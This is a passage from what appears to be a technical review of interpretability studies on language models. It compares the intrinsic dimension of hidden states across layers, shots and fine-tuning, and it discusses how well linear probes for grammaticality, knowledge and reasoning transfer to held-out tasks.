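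Joshi and colleagues write that the final-layer ID fell "especially in MLP outputs", which implies that it also fell, though less, in the residual stream. That contradicts Janapati and Ji, unless they used "across all layers" loosely. The averaging explains how the area and the last layer can move in opposite directions, but not what happens to the last hidden state. Measuring MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors on the same prompts, and reporting the final value for each number of shots, would show whether the two findings conflict.

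The fall in final-layer ID seen with multiple-choice questions also occurs with arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues gave Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters up to 50 solved sums before a new one. The final-layer ID fell as the number of examples grew, most clearly in the larger models, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. In the smaller models, accuracy dropped after a certain number of examples, so a lower final-layer ID does not always accompany better answers.

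Shots might also raise the ID because the examples differ from prompt to prompt, which has little to do with the task. Janapati and Ji drew a new random set of examples for each prompt, so their five-shot prompts vary in both the examples and the question. In the MMLU experiment of Doimo and colleagues, prompts within a subject probably shared their examples, yet the ID peak still rose from 14 to 16.5, so varied examples are unlikely to be the whole cause. Placing the same five examples before every question would isolate the effect of varying them.

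Janapati and Ji tested whether repeated examples caused the plateau. They drew from only 1,000 examples, so two 20-shot prompts had about a one in three chance of sharing at least one, compared with one in 40 for two five-shot prompts. Shared text could make the vectors artificially similar. But the ID still rose and levelled off when they used larger pools and never repeated an example, so repetition is unlikely to be the cause. They suggest instead that additional examples specify the task more clearly, which makes the model's representations of different inputs more alike.

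The shape of the profile was more stable than its level. Janapati and Ji found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, the curves for two or more shots correlated strongly. Comparisons between tasks are therefore less sensitive to the exact number of shots if every prompt has at least two. Zero-shot and one-shot profiles are a weaker basis for comparing tasks, and QQP also lacked a consistent hump with those prompts.

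### Why fine-tuning raised the dimension in one study but not the other

On MMLU, Doimo and colleagues found a higher peak after fine-tuning than with five shots. Janapati and Ji found the opposite order on all eight of their datasets, including MMLU, and their fine-tuned models stayed close to the zero-shot level. Both groups used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices and adds them to the model's unchanged original weights. Both used matrices of rank 64 and updated them after every 16 examples. Other parts of the set-up differed, as the table shows for Llama 3 8B.

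| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,439 | 1,000 |
| Epochs (passes through the examples) | 6 | 4 |
| Approximate number of updates | 540 | 250 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Estimator | GRIDE, 16th and 32nd neighbours | TwoNN |

The amount of training is the most likely explanation. In a longer experiment, Janapati and Ji trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B for 15 epochs on each dataset. The ID sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, with the largest changes in the later layers. They limited the comparison with shots to four epochs because the models tended to overfit after that, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. Llama 3 8B had clearly overfitted in the study by Doimo and colleagues, where it answered 94.8 per cent of its training questions correctly but only 64.8 per cent of the test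 questions.

Janapati and Ji saved their models after every epoch, so they could test this explanation without further training. After nine epochs, a model would have received about as many updates as the model in the other study, though each update would have been smaller. If its ID then exceeded the five-shot ID, the two studies would have measured an early and a late stage of the same process.

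The choice of summary and estimator may account for part of the gap. Doimo and colleagues note that from the middle of the network onwards, the ID was lowest in the settings whose clusters best matched the answer letters. Fine-tuned models had the best match, so they probably combine a high peak with low values in later layers. An average over layers would then show a smaller increase than the peak does. Doimo and colleagues also found that the estimate for Llama 3 8B changed with neighbourhood size, and TwoNN uses a much smaller neighbourhood than their version of GRIDE.

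*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* (2026) reports that shots preserve rich representations of the input, while fine-tuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task. This fits the lower ID that Janapati and Ji found after fine-tuning, but it does not explain a peak of 21 unless that peak depends on training after the models have stopped improving on new questions.

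The rise during longer fine-tuning recurs across tasks, since Janapati and Ji saw it on most of their datasets. It also makes tasks harder to compare, because a model may start overfitting sooner on an easy task such as sentiment classification than on exam questions. Two tasks trained for the same number of epochs can therefore be at different points of the rise.

### Pythia models during training

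Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has a profile, so Joshi and colleagues used the Pythia models to study how the profile first develops. Pythia's developers released 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training. The arithmetic prompts asked for the sum or product of a number from 0 to 99 and another from 1 to 50. In the Greater Than task, the model had to complete a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17".

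The hump in the residual stream's ID developed during training. On arithmetic, the ID first increased as the representations became more varied. Later in training, it peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar development in Pythia on ordinary text, so training produces the hump on both kinds of input.

The relation between the hump and correct answers generalises less well across tasks. On arithmetic, accuracy in the larger models began to rise after a low in ID instead of a peak. The low could be the end of the descent from the peak, but it may come several layers later, so a researcher who used the peak to find the layer where an answer forms could look too early. On Greater Than, the larger models' profiles are nearly flat, so neither a peak nor a low can be used to find that layer.

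Joshi and colleagues plot accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where an increase from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent looks as large as one from 10 to 100 per cent. Chance accuracy is also very low, because a random guess among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens is right about 0.002 per cent of the time. The model may therefore still get nearly every sum wrong at the layer where its accuracy appears to rise sharply.

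Joshi and colleagues also suggest that changes in ID during training can show whether a model is generalising or memorising. The arithmetic prompts are a weak test of this because each operation has only 5,000 possible combinations, many of which may have appeared in a model's training text. A more informative test would compare the ID for sums that occur in that text with the ID for sums that do not.

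### Sentences that differ in one grammatical feature

The experiments with shots and training used the same questions throughout. Baroni and colleagues instead kept the models fixed and compared English sentences that differ in one feature known to make a sentence more complex.

| Feature | More complex | Simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination instead of coordination | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting | The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting |
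| Centre-embedding instead of right-branching | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting |
| Ambiguous attachment instead of unambiguous | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold |

In the main experiment on subordination, each sentence had four clauses instead of the two shown here. A centre-embedded sentence places a relative clause between the subject and its verb, where readers find it harder than at the end. In the ambiguous sentence, either the friend or the mother could have given birth, but in the version with "boy", only the mother could have.

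The six models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Baroni and colleagues measured the ID of the last token's hidden state with TwoNN. For each model, they used the layers of its peak on ordinary text as a landmark. The more complex sentences generally had the higher ID, but at different depths for each feature:

- **Subordination.** The two curves overlapped at first and separated at or just before the ordinary-text peak, though considerably earlier in Qwen. From there on, the ID was clearly higher for subordinate clauses.
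- **Centre-embedding.** The ID was higher before the peak, and slightly beyond it in Pythia. The curves then merged or, in four of the six models, crossed, so that the simpler sentences had the higher ID.
- **Ambiguity.** The ID tended to be slightly higher for ambiguous sentences throughout the network, with no clear link to the peak.

The crossing may result from measuring the last token, which is in the relative clause of the right-branching sentence but in the main clause of the centre-embedded one. Baroni and colleagues suggest that ending on a nested clause raises the ID after the peak, as it does in sentences with subordinate clauses.

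Two further checks support a special role for nesting. The first used information imbalance, which measures how well the neighbours in one cloud predict those in another. In five models, starting around the peak, the subordinate sentences predicted their coordinate counterparts better than the coordinate sentences predicted them. Baroni and colleagues found no such asymmetry for centre-embedding, where the two sentences describe the same situation.

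As a second check, Baroni and colleagues removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to disrupt predictions for subordinate sentences more than for coordinate ones, and in four models the disruption was especially large within the peak. Qwen was most affected just after the peak, and in Gemma the effect was stronger for coordinate sentences. For the other features, removing layers did not affect the two versions differently.

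It is less certain that grammatical structure alone causes the differences in ID. All six models also assigned lower probabilities to the words of the more complex sentences. Baroni and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the sentences are harder, but rare or strange sentences might have a higher ID whatever their structure. Some of the subordinate sentences are strange as well as nested, such as those in which someone babbles that someone else is doubting. Testing subordinate sentences with more natural verbs, such as "say" and "think", would help to separate the two explanations.

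The results imply that grammatical tasks may not share a single profile. CoLA's examples cover many phenomena. If some raise the ID before the peak and others after it, the profile for the whole dataset depends on the mixture, and opposite effects could cancel. Two acceptability datasets could then have different profiles even with the same instruction and labels. Reporting a profile for each phenomenon would reveal this.

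Sentences in the ambiguity dataset end in various kinds of word, and their ID declined across most of the network instead of forming a clear hump. Baroni and colleagues attribute this decline to the varied endings, not to ambiguity. This agrees with what Osman and colleagues found for final nouns. In a CoLA prompt that ends in "Answer:", the last token is always the same, so effects that depend on the end of the sentence may be weaker or absent.

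Differences in text length are another reason not to compare ID levels directly. In this study, 100-word passages had the highest maximum ID, followed by the 18-word subordinate and coordinate sentences, and then the other two sets, which average 8 and 13 words. A short CoLA sentence may therefore have a lower ID than a long exam question because of length rather than grammar or knowledge.

The models also do not judge grammar in these experiments. They read only acceptable English sentences, without an instruction. The results show that hidden states are sensitive to structure, but not that ID differs between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Testing for that difference would require sentence pairs that differ only by one grammatical error, presented first on their own and then inside an acceptability question, and a model that answers the question well above the baseline.

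## Tests on tasks that were held out

Two tasks can have similar layer-wise profiles, but there is no agreed threshold for how similar they must be to count as showing the same trend. A stricter test is to train a probe on some tasks and apply it, unchanged, to a task it was not trained on. If the pattern is specific to the training tasks, the probe will do no better than guessing.

Training a new probe for each task tests whether the same layers work best on every task, while applying a trained probe to a new task tests whether the same direction within a layer works on every task. Either can be true without the other. Separate probes for tasks A and B may both work best at layer 15 but along unrelated directions, and a direction at layer 28 may work on both tasks even though A's best layer is 15.

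### Why the test must hold out whole tasks

Prompts from one benchmark share vocabulary, length and format. If they are split between the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by detecting the benchmark instead of the intended property.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) show in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* how much a probe's score can drop when the test subjects are held out of training. They split 16 MMLU subjects into two groups of eight by alphabetical order, which should have no bearing on how a model represents them. They then trained a probe on OLMo 3 7B to tell the groups apart and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the two groups' F1 scores, which is about 0.5 for guessing. When the training and test sets both contained questions from all 16 subjects, the probe scored 0.802. When the test subjects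 were absent from the training set, it scored 0.574, which was not significantly better than chance.

The significance test also changes. Shuffling the labels of individual questions gave the first score a p-value of 0.0001, but that treats the 1,600 questions as independent. All the questions in a subject share one label, so there are only 16 independent pieces of evidence, one per subject.

Held-out tasks can still share a format with the other tasks in their group. In a side experiment with three models, all five benchmarks in one group used images, compared with three of five in the other. Probes scored 0.858 to 0.899 on held-out benchmarks, but the scores fell to between 0.210 and 0.538 after the researchers removed whatever they could predict from the prompts' surface features and the presence of an image.

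### Knowledge and reasoning in 16 exam subjects

The main experiment tested whether models represent questions that call for knowledge differently from those that call for reasoning. The knowledge group covered anatomy, astronomy, clinical knowledge, world history, professional law, high-school biology, medical genetics and prehistory. The reasoning group covered abstract algebra, college and high-school mathematics, statistics, two physics subjects, formal logic and logical fallacies. Each question took its group label from its subject. As in Joshi and colleagues' study, all the questions shared one multiple-choice template, so the template's wording could not reveal a question's group.

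Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran 100 questions per subject through five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. At the last prompt token, they read three vectors in each layer: the attention output (or the output of whatever block does the same job), the MLP output and the residual stream. A 32-layer model therefore has 96 sites where the distinction could appear. For each site they calculated

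R = |μ_K − μ_R|² / (V_K + V_R),

where μ_K and μ_R are the average vectors of the two groups, and V_K and V_R are the groups' total variances. They first discarded the minor directions that together hold at most 5 per cent of the variance. If the two averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 4, R is 4/8, or 0.5.

They trained a linear probe at the site with the highest R. In each of five rounds, they left one or two subjects per group out of the training set and tested the probe on those subjects. They then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of site, for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 subjects into two labelled groups of eight. The p-value is the share of these divisions that score at least as well as the real one. The site has to be chosen again for each division because the best of 96 sites will look good for almost any division. Repeating the choice also compensates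 for a weakness in the scores, which is that the site was chosen using all 16 subjects, including those later held out.

The probes scored 0.78 to 0.81 on held-out subjects, which was significant in all five models. However, a classifier that used only counts of short character sequences in the prompts scored 0.768. To compare the two fairly, the researchers reduced both the models' vectors and the text counts to 64 features and trained the same kind of classifier on each. The text classifier then scored 0.755. The table shows how much higher the classifiers trained on the models' vectors scored, and what the original probes scored after the researchers removed everything that the text features could predict.

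| Model | Probe on held-out subjects | Advantage over text (p-value) | Probe after removing text features (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.781 | 0.048 (0.290) | 0.666 (0.012) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.804 | 0.070 (0.177) | 0.613 (0.066) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.805 | 0.047 (0.291) | 0.689 (0.015) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.796 | 0.017 (0.440) | 0.655 (0.042) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.805 | 0.051 (0.297) | 0.698 (0.020) |

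None of the advantages over text was significant, and none of the adjusted probes reached the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. From the adjusted vectors, a probe could still identify which of the 16 subjects a question came from, with a macro-F1 of 0.765 to 0.961, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. The models therefore represent each subject distinctly, but this experiment gives no firm evidence that they represent "knowledge" or "reasoning" as such.

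The hold-out by subject still let probes train on subjects similar to the ones they were tested on. Half of the reasoning group is mathematics or statistics, and each round held out at most two subjects per group. A probe tested on high-school mathematics had therefore always trained on at least two other mathematical subjects, and could have got much of its score just by detecting equations. Holding out all the mathematical subjects together would show whether the distinction extends to logic and physics.

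The negative result is also weak, as the researchers stress. Among the relabelled divisions, the 95th percentile of the advantage over text was between 0.108 and 0.129, so a model's vectors would have to score at least 0.86, against 0.755 for the text, to stand out. When the researchers added an artificial signal to OLMo's vectors along one random direction, the adjusted probe missed it in all ten attempts at a strength of two standard deviations and in five of ten at four. All five models in the table have a positive advantage over text, which is suggestive, but the results are not independent because the models read the same questions.

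### The most distinctive site changes with the tasks

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also tested whether the same site is best on other tasks. They repeated the search on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with ten options per question, and on a set of ten tasks in various formats from nine benchmarks. The table shows the site with the highest R, counting layers from 0.

| Model (layers) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Mixed benchmarks |
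|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (32) | 3, MLP | 3, MLP | 5, attention |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32) | 0, MLP | 0, MLP | 8, attention |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (32) | 2, MLP | 1, attention | 11, attention |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (64) | 1, attention | 11, MLP | 5, MLP |
| Gemma 4 31B (60) | 23, MLP | 12, attention | 14, MLP |

No model has the same best site on all three sets, and only OLMo and Apertus have the same one on both exam benchmarks. In four of the five models, the best site on MMLU is in the first four layers, far earlier than the usual peak in intrinsic dimension. Vectors in those layers are still close to the input words, which fits the finding that the text alone predicts the label almost as well.

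The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. Replacing R with a version that accounts for correlations between directions changed the selected site in every model. In OLMo, the best layer moved from 3 to 6, 20 or 21, depending on one setting of the new measure.

There may be no single best site. R was significantly high at 90 of OLMo's 96 sites and at 95 of Apertus's, so small changes in the data could easily move the maximum from one site to another. The maximum can therefore shift without the whole profile changing. The correlation between profiles on MMLU-Pro and on the mixed benchmarks ranged from −0.05 to 0.92, depending on the model and the type of vector, so some profiles carried over well even though their highest points did not.

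The separation between the two groups also did not change consistently during training. The researchers measured R at seven points during the training of OLMo 3 7B and eleven during the training of Apertus 1.0 8B, using ten MMLU subjects. Accuracy rose in both models, but the average R of the residual stream fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus. One training run per model is too few to tell which trend is more typical.

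### Near-perfect separation of four datasets

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much higher score on a similar question. Nabi took 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and 200 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and recorded the last prompt token's hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B. At layer 18, a single direction, from the average of one group to the average of the other, classified 399 of the 400 prompts correctly (99.75 per cent). A probe that could use all 1,024 entries of the vectors did no better.

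The test held out individual prompts rather than whole datasets, so the training set always contained other prompts from the same four sources. A classifier that only counted words also reached 96 per cent accuracy, or 16 errors in 400. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used only MATH-500 and PopQA, prompt length alone gave about 96.5 per cent. Nabi then balanced the lengths, which reduced that figure to about 65 per cent, but the difference in vocabulary remained. Nabi therefore claims only that one direction separates these groups of tasks, not that it represents reasoning.

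A researcher could run a stricter test with the four datasets by finding the direction from GSM8K and PopQA and applying it to MATH-500 and TriviaQA. Mathematical vocabulary would still appear only in GSM8K and MATH-500, so logic puzzles without numbers would be a better held-out task.

Nabi's second experiment examined transfer from a model to a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A new probe still separated the groups almost perfectly in the trained version, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.173 near layer 15. Nabi used a publicly available trained version, so some of the change may come from other differences between the models.

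A rotated direction can still be useful. Suppose the averages of two groups are 10 standard deviations apart and the points spread equally in all directions. Along a line at 63 degrees to the line that best separates them, the averages are still about 4.5 standard deviations apart, enough to rank the two groups almost perfectly. The cosine measures only how far the direction moved. Scoring the trained model's vectors along the old direction would show how well that direction still works.

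### Swapping the templates of two kinds of task

Giving every benchmark the same template removes differences in prompt wording more directly. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two benchmarks that mostly require knowledge, BioMixQA (biomedicine) and SciQ (school science), and two that mostly require reasoning, LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematics). They first used one template for the knowledge benchmarks and another for the reasoning benchmarks, then ran all four under both templates with the same questions, token position and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

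The probes predicted the letter of the correct option from the last token's hidden state, before the model had produced an answer. They did not classify questions as knowledge or reasoning. On BioMixQA and SciQ, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On LogiQA and MathQA, accuracy stayed near the baseline in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and in Qwen2.5 7B it rose above the baseline only from about layer 20.

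Averaged over the three models, peak accuracy was higher on BioMixQA and SciQ than on LogiQA and MathQA under either template. With the reasoning template, the last token attended more to the instructions, but the share of its attention on the question and options hardly changed. The templates' different wording therefore does not fully explain the contrast in accuracy.

The two benchmarks in each pair may still not belong in the same category. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's best accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.69 on SciQ, 0.22 on BioMixQA, 0.18 on LogiQA and 0.11 on MathQA. BioMixQA is much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ, so most of the apparent gap between knowledge and reasoning in this model comes from one easy science benchmark. Difficulty could explain the ordering equally well. A model that needs several steps of calculation to choose an option will not have computed the answer by the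 end of the prompt, so no probe could read it there.

These experiments test the first claim, about layers, but not the second. Wang and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each benchmark, so their results show that the rise has a similar profile across layers on BioMixQA and SciQ. A probe trained on SciQ and tested on BioMixQA would show whether the models represent the correct letter along the same direction in both.

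In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found that an apparent difference between tasks was largely a difference in how the questions ended. They measured how many entries of Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states were close to zero on 24 benchmarks, using the questions without any template. The benchmarks differed clearly in the first four layers. Adjusting for prompt length left their order almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.92). But when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the differences shrank and the correlation with the original order dropped to 0.37. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly on this measure with or without the added word.

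### Which layers a task needs

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Removing the layer and measuring the loss of accuracy tests use more directly. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from several models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tested them on different kinds of task.

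| Task | What it requires | Scoring | Layers whose removal hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | Likelihood | Early, with losses of up to 0.3 |
| Key-value retrieval | Finding the value paired with a key | Likelihood | The first few, with losses of up to 0.8 |
| MathQA | Choosing the answer to a mathematics problem | Likelihood | Early, with losses of up to 0.06, and some middle layers |
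| GSM8K | Writing out a solution to a mathematics problem | Generated text | Middle and late, with losses of more than 0.5 for a few layers |

The figures for the first three tasks come from Llama 3.1 8B, and those for GSM8K come from Qwen3 8B. Song and colleagues conclude that models retrieve knowledge in shallow layers and depend on deeper ones for reasoning. If that were right, the layers worth examining would depend on the kind of task.

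But the scoring method changes along with the task. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the available answers, while GSM8K requires a full written solution. The scoring method made a large difference in Song and colleagues' own results on MMLU. With likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers did serious harm. When the same models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses.

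One plausible reason is that errors accumulate in written solutions, which may take hundreds of tokens. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a slightly damaged model has many chances to go wrong, whereas picking an option takes only one good comparison. MathQA fits this explanation because its mathematics problems are scored by likelihood and late layers mattered little. However, its losses were small at every depth, which could also mean that the intact model was not much better than guessing.

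The pattern on GSM8K also varies. In Qwen3 8B, removing layers 6, 23 and 35 was among the most damaging. In a separate comparison with step-by-step prompts, Llama 3.1 8B depended most on its shallow and middle layers. Even on key-value retrieval, the older Llama 1 7B needed some middle layers that Llama 3.1 8B could do without. Scoring GSM8K by likelihood and HellaSwag by generation would show how much of the contrast comes from the tasks rather than the scoring method.

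These results are compatible with the probe studies. The residual stream carries information forward, so a probe may work best at layer 25 even if removing that layer does not hurt performance.

### Grammaticality probes trained on scrambled sentences

Grammaticality offers a cleaner test than knowledge and reasoning because a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence can share nearly all their words. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept all their test benchmarks out of the probes' training data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the last token's hidden state.

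They tested the probes, without further training, on CoLA, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, three benchmarks written or compiled by linguists. BLiMP contains pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", and SyntaxGym is a collection of test sentences for specific rules. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the AUC, the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Where the table shows a single value, both ends of the interval round to that number.

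| Model | Layer used | Relative depth | BLiMP | CoLA | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 16 | 0.63 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 of 26 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 of 42 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.60–0.65 |
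| OLMo 3 7B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probes' scores are all above chance and higher than those from the average probability that the model assigns to a sentence's words, which gave an AUC of about 0.6 on BLiMP, 0.62 to 0.70 on CoLA and close to 0.5 on SyntaxGym. Probability did better than the probes on pairs that differ in plausibility but not in grammar, such as an actor winning an award versus a battle. The probes thus seem to detect something more specific than how expected a sentence is. They also worked to some extent in other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained on English had an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, against 0.66 for probability.

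This is evidence that a direction transfers from one task to another, but the transfer is uneven. Within BLiMP, the probes had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.97 on agreement between determiners and nouns, but only 0.63 to 0.69 on ellipsis. Transfer was much better in the reverse direction, where probes trained on BLiMP separated the original sentences from the damaged ones with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. A scrambled sentence usually breaks several rules at once, so a probe trained on subtle violations can detect it easily. Training on scrambled sentences may not include any subtle violations.

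The evidence that the same layers work best across tasks is weaker. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best, but they based this on held-out scrambled sentences. They then used each model's best layer on all three benchmarks. That layer clearly works on BLiMP and CoLA, but another layer could work better on either. The chosen layers also range from 0.31 to 0.63 of the models' depth, so "middle" covers about a third of the network. Plotting the same probes' scores at every layer for each benchmark would show whether the same layer is best on each.

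The AUC of about 0.8 on CoLA suggests that hidden states can distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones even when a model's answers do not. In Joshi and colleagues' earlier results, no model beat the 70 per cent baseline when answering questions about CoLA sentences. However, an AUC is not comparable with an accuracy, and the two studies used different models and prompts.

### Transfer from one grammatical rule to another

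Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, treated 40 datasets from BLiMP as separate tasks. Each dataset tests one grammatical contrast, such as subject-verb agreement. They fitted a probe to each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model, and did this for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

They used the simplest linear probe possible. If μ₁ is the average hidden state of the grammatical sentences and μ₀ that of the ungrammatical ones, the direction is

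θ = μ₁ − μ₀,

and the probe classifies a new, centred hidden state x as grammatical if θ · x is greater than 0. Because the probe depends only on two averages, it has little opportunity to exploit quirks of the training sentences.

On average, 55.9 per cent of the probes succeeded at the final punctuation mark, ranging from about 8 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 94 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding combinations that trained and tested on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average, so most of the successes involved transfer to a different phenomenon. Accuracy was still about 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the direction is partly shared across phenomena and partly specific to each.

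To count as successful, a probe had to be significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. With two equally common classes, 56 per cent accuracy could be enough. The success rates therefore show how widely some shared signal extends, but not how well a probe for one rule would detect another.

Two controls make the result more convincing. The probes found nothing beyond noise at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, as they should, and found a signal from the next word onwards. Li and Kim also trained probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, to reverse the usual link between grammar and probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, which would be hard to explain if the probes mainly detected probability.

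Li and Kim then tested transfer to 26 datasets about other properties that can affect how acceptable a sentence seems, including plausibility, factual truth and how easily readers can picture the scene. Only 11.2 per cent of the probes trained on grammar succeeded on these datasets, and 11.5 per cent of the probes trained on the other properties succeeded on grammar. Grammatical contrasts thus share a direction with one another much more often than with other kinds of acceptability. Li and Kim conclude that their probes mostly detect grammaticality but also pick up some general acceptability.

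Li and Kim studied only the final hidden layer, so their results support the transfer of a direction but don't show whether the same layer is best across tasks. Together with the work of Wang, Qiu and colleagues, their study makes a fairly strong case for a shared direction in grammar. The case for one in knowledge or reasoning is considerably weaker.

Some of that difference may come from the data. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have almost the same vocabulary, whereas anatomy and algebra questions do not. A fair comparison would need reasoning questions with similarly matched wording, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is?" These have the same answer, but the second requires an extra step.

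### What a transfer test for sentiment would need

Sentiment would suit the same design. A researcher could find the direction that separates positive from negative sentences in SST-2 and apply it to product reviews or social media posts. Rotten Tomatoes would be too easy a target because it shares its source with SST-2. The probe would also have to beat a classifier that uses only the text, since words such as "superb" and "dull" are enough to classify many reviews. Pairs such as "dull" and "far from dull" would make it harder to classify reviews from such words. Training a new sentiment classifier at every layer, as Cheng and colleagues did, shows where sentiment is easy to read on one dataset. Applying each layer's classifier to the second dataset as well would show whether the best layer recurs and whether its direction transfers.

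## Whether geometry predicts accuracy on every task

Researchers normally need labelled answers to find the layer at which a model solves a task, or the best model for that task. If the geometry of the representations predicted accuracy, they would not need the labels. Several studies report such a link, but some compare the layers of one model, some compare different models, and others follow one model through training.

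### Sentiment and toxicity classifiers at each layer

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) on ordinary text marks the layers where representations become useful for classification. They used 25,000 IMDb film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 30,588 online comments, half of them toxic. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at every layer of five models, without changing the models. They trained the classifiers on 80 per cent of the texts and measured accuracy on the other 20 per cent.

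In all five models, accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the ID peak and stayed high afterwards. OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes late and its accuracy still levelled off within it, so a fixed depth can't explain the match.

The result locates the plateau only roughly, because the peak spans about 40 per cent of the network in most of the models. It also doesn't link the ID of a layer to the accuracy at that layer. Suppose a model has IDs of 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 at five successive depths, and a classifier scores 60, 75, 90, 90 and 90 per cent at those depths. Accuracy stops rising at the ID peak, but an ID of 10 goes with 60 per cent accuracy at the first depth and 90 per cent at the last. The correlation between ID and accuracy across the five depths is only 0.47.

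The ID is measured on ordinary text, so each model has the same peak for both tasks. The peak therefore can't show whether sentiment becomes readable a few layers before toxicity, or which of the two is harder for the model.

### Comparing layers, models and tasks

A correlation between geometry and accuracy across layers helps a researcher choose a layer within one model. A correlation across models helps them choose a model for one task. A correlation across tasks would help them predict which tasks a given model does well. None of these correlations implies the others. Four pairs of figures from Joshi and colleagues show that the direction can even reverse. In these figures, intrinsic dimension (ID) is measured on the last layer's MLP output.

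| Model | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2 ID | COPA accuracy (%) | COPA ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.30 | 17.43 | 78.20 | 22.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 80.16 | 9.71 | 84.80 | 15.41 |

On both tasks, the Instruct model is more accurate and has the lower ID. But each model is more accurate on COPA than on SST-2, even though its ID is higher on COPA. A lower ID therefore accompanies higher accuracy across these models but lower accuracy across these tasks. Mistral 7B and all the other Llama models except Llama 2 7B also have both higher accuracy and higher ID on COPA.

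Correlations across layers need particularly careful interpretation. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so 24 layers provide fewer than 24 independent pieces of evidence. Two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will also often correlate, even if neither affects the other.

### Entropy, curvature and invariance on 32 embedding tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on far more tasks than Cheng and colleagues did. They used each layer's output as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text, and tested it on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten involve classification, nine sentence similarity, six clustering, four ranking candidate texts by relevance and three recognising related pairs. The models were Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which reads a text in both directions), Mamba (which replaces attention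 with a recurrent mechanism) and LLM2Vec (a set of language models adapted to read in both directions).

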